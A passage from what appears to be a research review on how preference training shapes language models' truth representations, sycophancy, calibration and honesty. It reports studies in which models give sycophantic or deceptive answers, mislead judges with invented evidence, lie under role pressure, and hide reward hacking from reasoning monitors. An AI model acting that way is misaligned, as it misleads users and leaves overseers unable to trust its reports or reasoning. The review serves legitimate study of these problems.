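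The "true" attribute in these experiments is just the one that usually follows the subject. If nearly every writer repeated the same myth, a network could learn a truth direction in the same way, with the myth on the true side. Prediction alone can therefore produce a truth direction, but this account gives no reason to expect that direction to separate truth from common belief.

### Simple facts keep their direction

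Du and colleagues compared the truth direction in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Tülu's supervised version and Meta's Instruct version. The three directions were nearly the same, with high cosine similarity. The researchers then tested whether a probe built on the base model also worked on the two later versions. For each of six sets of statements, they used a probe built from the other five.

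The table gives their results for the Instruct model. The steering effect ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch between "TRUE" and "FALSE").

| Statements about | Accuracy, Instruct's own probe | Accuracy, base model's probe | Steering, own direction | Steering, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
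| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's probe did better than the Instruct model's own probe on three of the six sets, and the base model's direction steered the Instruct model at least as well as the Instruct model's own direction on five. Results were just as close for the supervised version and for Mistral 7B, a model from another company.

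The same method did find a difference for refusal, which makes its finding of no difference for truth more informative. The Instruct model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1, while removing the base model's refusal direction cut it only to 95. Removing the refusal direction found in Tülu's supervised version, which had received no preference training, cut refusals to 36. Much of the new refusal direction can therefore come from imitation.

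The results for cities suggest that the representation of truth did change. The same base-model probe correctly classified 81 per cent of the base model's activations and 96 per cent of the Instruct model's. True and false statements may be further apart in the Instruct model, or post-training may have shifted all the activations so that the probe's fixed cut-off falls in a better place. Reporting AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, would have distinguished between these explanations.

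The base model and the later models could share the same truth direction, even though activations copied from the later models often failed in the base model. Copying an activation replaces everything the network holds at that point in the text, including information about how to answer, and the base model may be unable to use that other information.

Du and colleagues also tested statements from Tülu's own fine-tuning data, in case their results held only for facts that fine-tuning had never touched. The places in the network where copying an activation affected the output were again almost the same before and after training. But all of their statements had undisputed answers, so they could not tell whether training had taught a model to separate truth from common belief.

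### Answers changed to agree with the user

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of statements in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction (for example, that Peter Pan can fly) and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a probe trained on any one of these five kinds worked well on the others.

They also built a set of sycophantic answers. They asked the model a multiple-choice science question without context, then asked it again with a message in which an expert gave a short biography and a preferred answer. If the model abandoned its original answer for the expert's, they counted the new answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with a case where the same expert preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't tell them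 apart just by detecting agreement.

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these pairs, barely better than guessing. To see whether post-training was responsible, Ying and colleagues repeated the test in base models, using probes trained on every kind of statement except ethical ones. The AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B base models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. Even 0.74 is far below what the same probes achieve on facts, so post-training seems to have widened a gap that already existed.

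The size of this effect depends on how the researchers fit the probe. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only under stronger regularisation, which discourages the probe from relying on large weights. The effect could still be real in those models, but it needs replication because it depends on this setting.

It is also unclear whether the changed answers were lies. The user in every prompt had a doctorate and said they were confident, and an expert's opinion is some evidence about the right answer. A model that took it as evidence would represent its new answer as true, and a truth probe would be correct not to flag it. The 70B model changed its answer on only 8.5 per cent of questions, and did so more often when it had been unsure or wrong at first, which fits this explanation. Ying and colleagues got similar results using only questions that the model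 had first answered correctly, but an expert can also persuade someone to give up a right answer. If post-training makes models treat a user's opinion as stronger evidence, the AUROC could fall without any change in how they represent truth.

### One probe for everything

A probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that probes trained on one kind of statement fail to find it. They also found directions that work for only one kind of statement. After removing the directions shared between datasets from the activations, they could still train probes that were accurate on their own kind of statement and near chance on the rest.

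The combined probe could succeed even if the model has no single notion of truth. A linear probe can add together one direction that works for facts and another that works for sycophantic answers, and the sum will classify both as long as the two don't interfere. In one of the datasets, the prompts told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies because those statements broke the user's expectation. A probe that succeeds on that dataset as well as on ordinary facts must be detecting something other than whether a statement is true.

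Steering gives another reason for doubt. Ying and colleagues fitted a general direction to facts and sycophantic answers together, then added it to Llama 3.1 8B's activations while the model processed 1,024 factual questions. They measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The general direction narrowed this gap by 0.07 on average, lowering the odds of the right answer relative to the wrong one by about 7 per cent. Directions specific to one kind of statement widened the gap by 0.05, raising those odds by about 5 per cent. However, the direction specific to sycophancy narrowed the gap more than the general one did.

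These effects are far smaller than those Du and colleagues found when they steered the same family of models. The experiments used different directions and strengths, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But Du and colleagues measured whether the model called a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", while Ying and colleagues measured which answer it favoured, so the contrast may be a real case of the gap between how a model labels a statement and what it does with it, which Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example illustrates.

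### How both findings can hold

The two studies have one pair of models in common, Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. Du and colleagues found that the truth direction for facts was almost the same in both models, while Ying and colleagues found that it was worse at detecting sycophantic answers in the Instruct version. These results are compatible because a direction can stay the same while some activations move relative to it.

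Suppose again that activations consist of two numbers, and that a true fact differs from a false one by (1, 0) in both models, so the direction for facts is (1, 0) before and after training. Suppose also that in the base model an honest answer differs from a sycophantic one by (2, 2), so their scores along the direction for facts differ by 2. If post-training changes that difference to (1, 3), the scores differ by only 1, and the AUROC falls if the scatter around each average stays the same. The combined direction (1, 1) still separates both pairs, because along it true and false facts differ by 1 and honest and sycophantic answers differ by 4 in both models.

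The most plausible account is therefore that post-training preserves how a model represents simple facts but changes the internal states behind sycophantic answers. The stability of the truth direction counts against the claim that models need feedback to represent truth. The change in sycophantic answers counts against the view that training affects only the final choice of words, because the probes detect it in activations partway through the network. This change could reflect a new connection between the user's opinion and an existing truth direction, or a new representation of when to agree.

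### Separating the stages

Neither comparison isolates preference training. Ying and colleagues compared base models with finished chat models, and Meta's Instruct model was not trained from Du and colleagues' supervised model. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a better comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each training stage.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained truth probes on these checkpoints with up to a million labelled statements. Each false statement replaced the correct answer with one that was true of someone else, such as another soldier's branch of the armed forces. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

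| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| Finished base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
| After post-training | 0.904 | 0.938 |

The AUROCs after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation and in the final model were within 0.002 of one another. Almost all of the small gain from post-training therefore came before preference training, and pretraining had contributed far more. When the probes had only 1,000 labels, however, preference training raised the 7B model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.86, which suggests that it made truth slightly easier to find. The 32B model showed no such gain.

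Some of the gain from supervised fine-tuning may come from the format, because Wu and Wei presented every statement as a user's message, and supervised fine-tuning gives a model much more training on that format. Post-training also doesn't always help. It improved the probes at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5, but a post-trained Qwen3.5 model did slightly worse than expected from the trend in its family's base models.

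These results are a weak test of contingent feedback, because the preference data for Olmo 3 consisted of other models' answers. The final stage used reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs, and the AUROC still barely changed, but that stage relied heavily on automatic checks. No stage in this comparison gave the model many human judgements of what it had just written.

Wu and Wei refitted their probes at each checkpoint, so their results don't show whether the truth direction moved. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested how Olmo 2 keeps track of which items in a prompt go together. They compared probes refitted at each post-training stage with a frozen probe, which is fitted once and reused unchanged, and found that the frozen probe's accuracy changed differently across the stages.

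Some evidence comes from a property other than truth. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined a direction in Olmo models that tracks whether a prompt looks like a test. The direction's cosine similarity between the supervised, preference-trained and final reasoning models was at least 0.998, where 1 means an identical direction. The base model's direction had a similarity to the later ones of only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. For this property, supervised fine-tuning changed the direction, but preference training barely did.

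Reinforcement learning can have a larger effect. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that after training with GRPO, a probe could still distinguish reasoning tasks from factual recall, but the similarity between the probe's direction and the original direction had dropped to about 0.45. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that in Tülu 3.1, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards steadily reduced the number of dimensions over which activations spread, unlike the two earlier stages. Neither result is about truth, but they make it risky to assume that a truth direction would stay the same after heavy reinforcement learning.

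A low cosine similarity can exaggerate such a change. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every dimension equal weight, although activations barely vary along most of them. Ying and colleagues used a version that weights each dimension by how much the activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top \Sigma\, b}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}\,\sqrt{b^\top \Sigma\, b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are two probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Take the directions (1, 0) and (1, 5), and suppose that the first number has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.01. The ordinary similarity is only 0.20, but the weighted one is above 0.99, because the second number hardly affects any score. The weighted measure is the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the same statements. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred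 between datasets, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity.

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of preference training by comparing instruction-tuned models with their preference-trained successors in four families, including Olmo 2 and Tülu 3. They measured how activations rotate from one layer to the next. Preference training changed this rotation slightly more for value-laden concepts, such as justice (an average shift of 1.74), than for factual ones (1.47). This is weak evidence that facts are better protected, because the measure does not track truth and they had classed war, the concept that shifted most, as factual.

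### Where sycophantic answers change

No comparable test has followed a truth probe's performance on sycophantic answers through every stage of training, but related work suggests that supervised fine-tuning and preference training both matter. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) examined 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In most of these histories, the model already gave way to users' opinions before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, this tendency rose sharply during pretraining, when the developers added data containing instructions.

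The base model, however, predicted little about which questions the final model gave way on. Huang and Cai first predicted the final model's pattern from its answers without pressure, then measured how much of the remaining error an earlier checkpoint's pattern removed. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the supervised checkpoint removed 53 per cent of that error and the preference-trained one removed 92 per cent. Preference training can therefore change which questions a model gives way on even if the information about truth in its activations stays the same. Huang and Cai also cite Gupta and colleagues, who found that Olmo 2's internal directions for following misleading cues were largely in place after supervised fine-tuning.

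The prompt's format makes all comparisons with base models harder to interpret. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared how often the base and post-trained versions of Olmo 2 7B abandoned a right answer to follow a misleading cue. In plain text, the base model did so 33 per cent of the time and the post-trained model 43 per cent. In a chat format, the rates were 19 and 77 per cent, but on only 31 questions, because the base model rarely answered correctly in that format even without a cue. Some of the apparent effect of post-training may therefore come from testing base models in a format they handle badly.

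With multiple-choice questions, a change in which letter a model prefers can also be mistaken for a change in sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered SmolLM3 3B along a direction meant to control sycophancy. Steering either way made sycophantic answers less likely. It also strongly shifted the model's preference between the letters A and B, and reversing the steering reversed that shift. The direction therefore seems to have controlled the choice of letter more than any tendency to agree.

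A more decisive experiment would fit a truth probe to a base model, freeze it, and apply it after each training stage to the same facts and the same sycophantic answers, alongside probes refitted at each stage. Two versions of preference training would start from the same supervised checkpoint, one using judgements of the model's own answers and the other using judgements of another model's answers. If the frozen probe lost accuracy on sycophantic answers only in the first version, that would be direct evidence that contingent feedback changes how a model represents them.

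## Does preference training make models more honest?

A model's answers can drift away from its own estimate of the truth while a probe of its internal activations still predicts the truth as accurately as before. Preference training has caused this drift when raters preferred good news or agreement, while rewards aimed at candour have reduced it. The early experiments could not detect it because they measured only whether answers were true.

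### Truer answers, worse calibration

In 2022 OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations and human rankings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When asked to answer using only a text in the prompt, it made something up in 21 per cent of its answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. A year later, OpenAI reported that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after post-training.

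These gains in truthfulness don't show that the models became more honest, because TruthfulQA penalizes a model for repeating a myth whether or not the model represents the myth as false.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. On multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between GPT-4's probabilities and its accuracy was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards.

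Much of a model's knowledge of how reliable its answers are probably survives preference training. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that preference training made their model overconfident, but that they could mostly undo this by dividing its logits, the numbers it converts into probabilities, by 2.5. With two possible answers, that turns a probability of 0.89 into 0.70. Applying the same correction to every question can't restore lost knowledge, so the trained model must still have distinguished its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones. In 2023 Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the confidence several chat models stated in words was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

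### Raters who like agreement

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five chat assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user said they liked it, and often gave up a right answer when the user asked whether they were sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in the raters' choices. They labelled about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data for 23 features, such as how truthful, friendly or authoritative each answer was, and used these to predict which answer the rater had picked. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. In another test, the reward model used for Claude 2 scored a well-written answer that endorsed a user's misconception above a brief true one about 95 per cent of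 the time. This happened less often when the true answer also explained the misconception, but the reward model still sometimes scored the sycophantic answer higher, and human raters still sometimes chose it.

Raters' preferences aren't the only source of sycophancy, since Huang and Cai found it in most of their models before post-training. But a change in feedback can make it much worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said this happened partly because a new reward, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened another reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

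In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward based on people's approval. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs, and people had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, the judges approved more answers, but no more of the answers were right. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The models learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to check.

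Wen and colleagues measured only the answers and the judges' reactions. To call a model dishonest, we also need to measure what it represents as true, because a model can learn which arguments win approval without representing its answer as wrong.

### Belief and claim in a simulated shop

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured both. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to truth. Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it.

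Their main experiment used 1,200 shopping scenarios. The model played an assistant in an online shop with three products, such as televisions. The customer could see only the prices, while the assistant also had a list of each product's features. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or didn't mention the feature. A customer would be happiest to hear that the cheapest product had it, so in the last two cases the honest answer was not the most pleasing one.

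A stronger language model read each reply and recorded whether the assistant had claimed that the product had the feature, denied it or left it uncertain. To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the assistant about the feature as a multiple-choice question and took the probability it gave to the relevant answer as its first token. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

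Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claimed were true, $\mu_0$ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claimed were true. The quantity $r$ is an ordinary correlation between belief and claim.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, $r$ is about 0.95 and the index is 0.05. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the asserted and denied statements both have an average probability of 0.5, so $r$ is zero and the index is 1. If it denies the first two and asserts the others, $r$ is about −0.95 and the index is again 0.05. In the last case the model lies consistently, so its claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest model's do, but the sign of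 $r$ distinguishes it from an honest model.

Preference training for customer satisfaction raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
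| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

Both "before" models already answered like chat assistants, so this comparison isolates preference training better than one between a base model and a finished product. When the list omitted the feature, Llama 3 8B left the matter uncertain in 62.3 per cent of its replies before preference training and in 9.7 per cent afterwards. The association between the list's contents and the model's claims, on a standard measure from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

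Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased deception more when the truth was unknown than when it was unfavourable. For Llama 3 8B, the odds of a false or unsupported claim rose about 21-fold when the truth was unknown and 16-fold when it was unfavourable. But the rates of such claims rose about fourfold and nearly sixfold respectively, so which increase is larger depends on the measure. The trained model usually told customers that a product had a feature even when it had information that the product lacked it.

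The training raised satisfaction scores, as its designers intended, with more than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies earning the top score, 48 per cent more than before. Misleading replies also became more common, including "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead. For example, an assistant selling an investment fund might mention its strong past returns but not its high risk. A test that checked each sentence against the model's beliefs wouldn't count paltering as dishonest. Yet paltering did more harm than any of the other three habits the researchers tracked, and the loss to customers associated with it nearly doubled after training. The labels for these habits are less reliable than the figures in the table, because people asked to apply them agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance.

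### Did the beliefs change too?

Liang and colleagues think training left the model's grasp of the facts largely intact but made it less committed to reporting them. If training had instead convinced the model that the products had the features, its claims would have been wrong but honest.

The evidence comes from grouping the cases by how strongly the model believed that the product had the feature. After training, the model claimed the feature more often at most levels of belief, and the increase was especially large where belief was low. A change in belief alone would have moved cases into the high-belief groups without making claims more common in the low ones, so the model's claims did diverge from its beliefs. Beliefs may still have changed too, and testing for that would require comparing each one with the product list before and after training. But when the product lacked the feature,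 the prompt included that fact, so ignorance is unlikely to explain those false claims.

"Indifference" may be too strong a word, though, because the index also rises if a model still bases its claims on its beliefs but lowers its threshold for making them. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief passes the threshold. If the threshold produces claims in 40 per cent of cases, the average for Llama 3 8B before training, the index is 0.15. If it produces claims in 83 per cent, the average after training, the index is 0.36. In this idealised case, lowering the threshold alone raises the index by about 0.2, although the claims still depend entirely on the model's beliefs.

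The table fits a mixture of the two. The trained Llama 3 8B claimed the feature 98 per cent of the time when the product had it and 68 per cent of the time when it didn't. A seller who says "yes" unless quite sure the answer is no is dishonest, but still takes some account of the facts.

The belief measure is limited too, because it relies on the model's answers to multiple-choice questions, which are also outputs. Preference training could teach a model to please people in conversation without changing these answers, or it could change both. A truth probe applied to the same replies would give a second estimate of belief that depends less on how the model answers questions.

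### Separating honesty from accuracy

In 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues published MASK, a benchmark that tests honesty in a wider range of situations. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral ways, and treated its answer as a belief only if it was consistent. They then gave the model a reason to say something else. In one case, they had the model act as a member of the publicity team for the Fyre Festival, a 2017 music event whose organiser went to prison for fraud, and asked it whether customers had been scammed. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted the model's own belief, whether or not the statement was true.

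MASK scored accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the facts. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, and many leading models lied in a large share of cases. This is a good reason not to treat the early TruthfulQA gains as gains in honesty. MASK doesn't show how much of the lying came from preference training, because it tested finished models. Much of the pressure to lie came from instructions in the prompt, and following instructions is one of the main things post-training teaches. A model may therefore lie for an employer because training made it obedient, even if no rater rewarded a lie.

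### Why guessing pays

A model that doesn't know an answer can be honest by saying so, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most tests don't reward this. The paper attributes some of base models' mistakes to facts that follow no pattern, such as an obscure person's birthday, which a model can't work out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of them wrong.

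That doesn't explain why the mistakes survive post-training, when a developer could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame the way models are graded. Nearly all the popular benchmarks they examined gave one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing could raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and has a 20 per cent chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it always answers, it gets 68 right and 32 wrong on average. If it admits ignorance on the 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Under ordinary grading, guessing scores higher, by 68 to 60. If the grader subtracts a point for each wrong answer, guessing scores 36 and admitting ignorance still scores 60.

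OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, showed the same trade-off. The older o4-mini declined to answer only 1 per cent of questions, and got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. On a leaderboard based on accuracy, o4-mini would rank higher, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

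Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it needs to be. If the threshold is $t$, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $t/(1-t)$ points and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with a probability $p$ of being right then expects to gain

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a mistake costs three points, so the model in the example should keep its 20 per cent guesses to itself.

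The argument about incentives is convincing, but it is less clear how much benchmark scores shape training. Benchmarks affect a model's weights only through developers, who may choose training methods that improve the scores or use the same kind of grading as a reward. Raters can create the same incentive if they prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, as the worked example of preference training showed.

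Mehul Damani and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for misplaced confidence to the reward. Their models gave an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earned one point minus a penalty of $(1-q)^2$, and a wrong answer earned no point and a penalty of $q^2$. A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right loses an average of 0.16 points to the penalty if it states a confidence of 0.2, but 0.8 points if it states a confidence of 1. It therefore scores best by reporting its true chance of being right. Training with this penalty greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, whereas training on correctness alone made calibration worse.

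### How often current models guess

Leading models still differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* says the test has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The table combines results from two Artificial Analysis articles, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which has the November results.

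| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guesses more readily than the model it replaced, although it answers more questions correctly than almost any other model. The rate can be high even when most of its answers are right, because the rate excludes correctly answered questions.

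In September, on an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-6 Astra 63 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Their hallucination rates were 15 and 51 per cent, which means that out of every 100 questions, Argon gave 7 or 8 wrong answers and Astra about 19. Astra led by 13 points on accuracy, but the overall scores, which take wrong answers into account, were 42 for Argon and 43 for Astra.

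Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 per cent when the questions changed, while GPT-6 Astra's barely moved, so rates from the two versions of the questions aren't comparable. The revision removed questions that were too easy or already public and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

The company's overall ranking of models now also rewards declining to answer instead of guessing, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues asked for. AA-Omniscience contributes up to 15 points out of 100, ten for accuracy and five for a low hallucination rate. The model in the earlier example would earn 6.8 of these points by guessing on all 40 questions and 11 by declining them.

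None of these rates measures dishonesty directly. A model that gives a wrong answer it is confident of has made an honest mistake, and the test doesn't measure confidence. The differences also can't be attributed to preference training, because these products differ in their training text, size and every later stage of training. Argon does show that a model can know a great deal and still usually decline to answer when it doesn't know.

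### Training away the admission

Training can also teach a model not to mention something it continues to do. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in which a small training run put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. The behaviour was reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes a test but doesn't solve the problem.

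During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If both increases cover the same hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

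In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model went on mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any released model, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. The run also did not test human preferences, but a rater who marks down answers for admitting a fault could similarly discourage a model from admitting faults.

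### Rewarding the admission

In late 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and reporting whether it had followed them. A separate model judged the confession only for honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the main answer. The model could therefore admit to cheating on a test without losing any reward, whereas hiding it could reduce the reward for the confession.

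The researchers then ran tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating or ignoring instructions. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess to about a fifth of its misbehaviour.

Joglekar and colleagues report that the model often confessed even before this training, which improved its confessions only modestly. So the model apparently already had much of the information about what it had done wrong, and the reward made it report that information more often. This fits the hypothesis that feedback changes how a model uses its representations without changing the representations themselves. But the result doesn't depend on examining the model's internals, so it can't rule out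 new representations.

Confessions also don't change the main answer, so a user who reads only that answer can still be misled, even if the model confesses to everything below it. And the judge must be able to recognise a false confession, which is easier when a log shows that the model edited a test file than when the confession is about whether the model believed its own advice.

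## Does it matter what the reward depends on?

A mother who answers her baby's babble and a rater who scores a model's output both respond to what the learner has just done, but have little else in common.

| | Caregiver answering a child | Rater scoring a model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first? | Often the child, by babbling, pointing or looking | A user writes a prompt, the model answers, and the rater comes last |
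| Do both have the same object in view? | Usually | Rarely, because there is only text |
| Does the exchange continue? | Yes, and the child can try again | Usually not, because the score ends it |
| Does a misunderstanding have a cost? | Yes, the child may go without the milk | Hardly any for the rater, who doesn't have to use the answer |
| Does the judge adapt? | Yes, caregivers respond differently as the child grows | Raters follow set instructions, and the reward model usually stays the same during a training run |

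Developers can change most of what the reward depends on. They can reward a whole conversation instead of one reply, or base the reward on an outcome, such as whether a program runs, instead of a judge's rating.

### Approval of a single reply

A clarifying question does little good until somebody answers it, so a rater who sees only the question has a reason to mark it down. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, tested whether models ask fewer questions than people do. They looked for three kinds of communicative grounding: asking what somebody meant, asking a follow-up question, and acknowledging what somebody said. They took 100 conversations each from emotional support chats, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. Each time the supporter, teacher or persuader was due to speak, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and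 had it write the next message.

In one lesson, a student said she was the leader of her class, like a president or a mayor. The real teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" to check what she meant. GPT-3.5's reply congratulated her and moved on to the responsibilities of leadership.

Overall, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain one of the three acts. In the emotional support chats, people asked follow-up questions in 28 per cent of their messages and clarifying questions in 3 per cent, while GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11 per cent and no clarifying questions. But in the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. The count of acknowledgements was also strict, excluding any message that did something else as well, such as saying "I understand" and then giving advice.

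Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation, saving ten versions at each stage to find out which stage was responsible. They measured how closely the model's use of each act matched the people's at the same points in a conversation, after correcting for chance. Agreement showed no clear change during supervised fine-tuning, but fell for all three acts during preference optimisation.

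Between the supervised and preference-trained versions of the model, follow-up questions fell from 20 to 16 per cent of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12 to 19 per cent and clarifying questions from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. Preference training therefore mostly affected when this model used these acts. In a separate family of models trained on human feedback, both the frequency and the timing of the acts got worse.

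The preference data are a likely cause. In the set used for Mistral, 18.4 per cent of rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8 per cent of preferred ones. Those preferences were synthetic, so they are poor evidence of what people want. Prompting didn't solve the problem. When told to ask questions, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 42 per cent of its messages, far more than people did, and its few clarifying questions still came at the wrong moments.

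*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines logs of real conversations with chatbots. Users asked for or gave clarification in 6 per cent of their turns and the chatbots in 2 per cent, and users asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did. Users and assistants have different jobs, so these gaps reflect less badly on the chatbots than they seem to. In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of their turns.

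More worryingly, users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with chatbots, compared with 3 per cent with the human assistants. The chatbots also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for the human assistants. Some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks between the sets of conversations.

Misunderstandings also tended to continue. In one set of logs, the chance that a user's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 12 per cent at the start of a conversation and 30 per cent right after another such turn. One failure may lead to the next, or some requests may just be hard.

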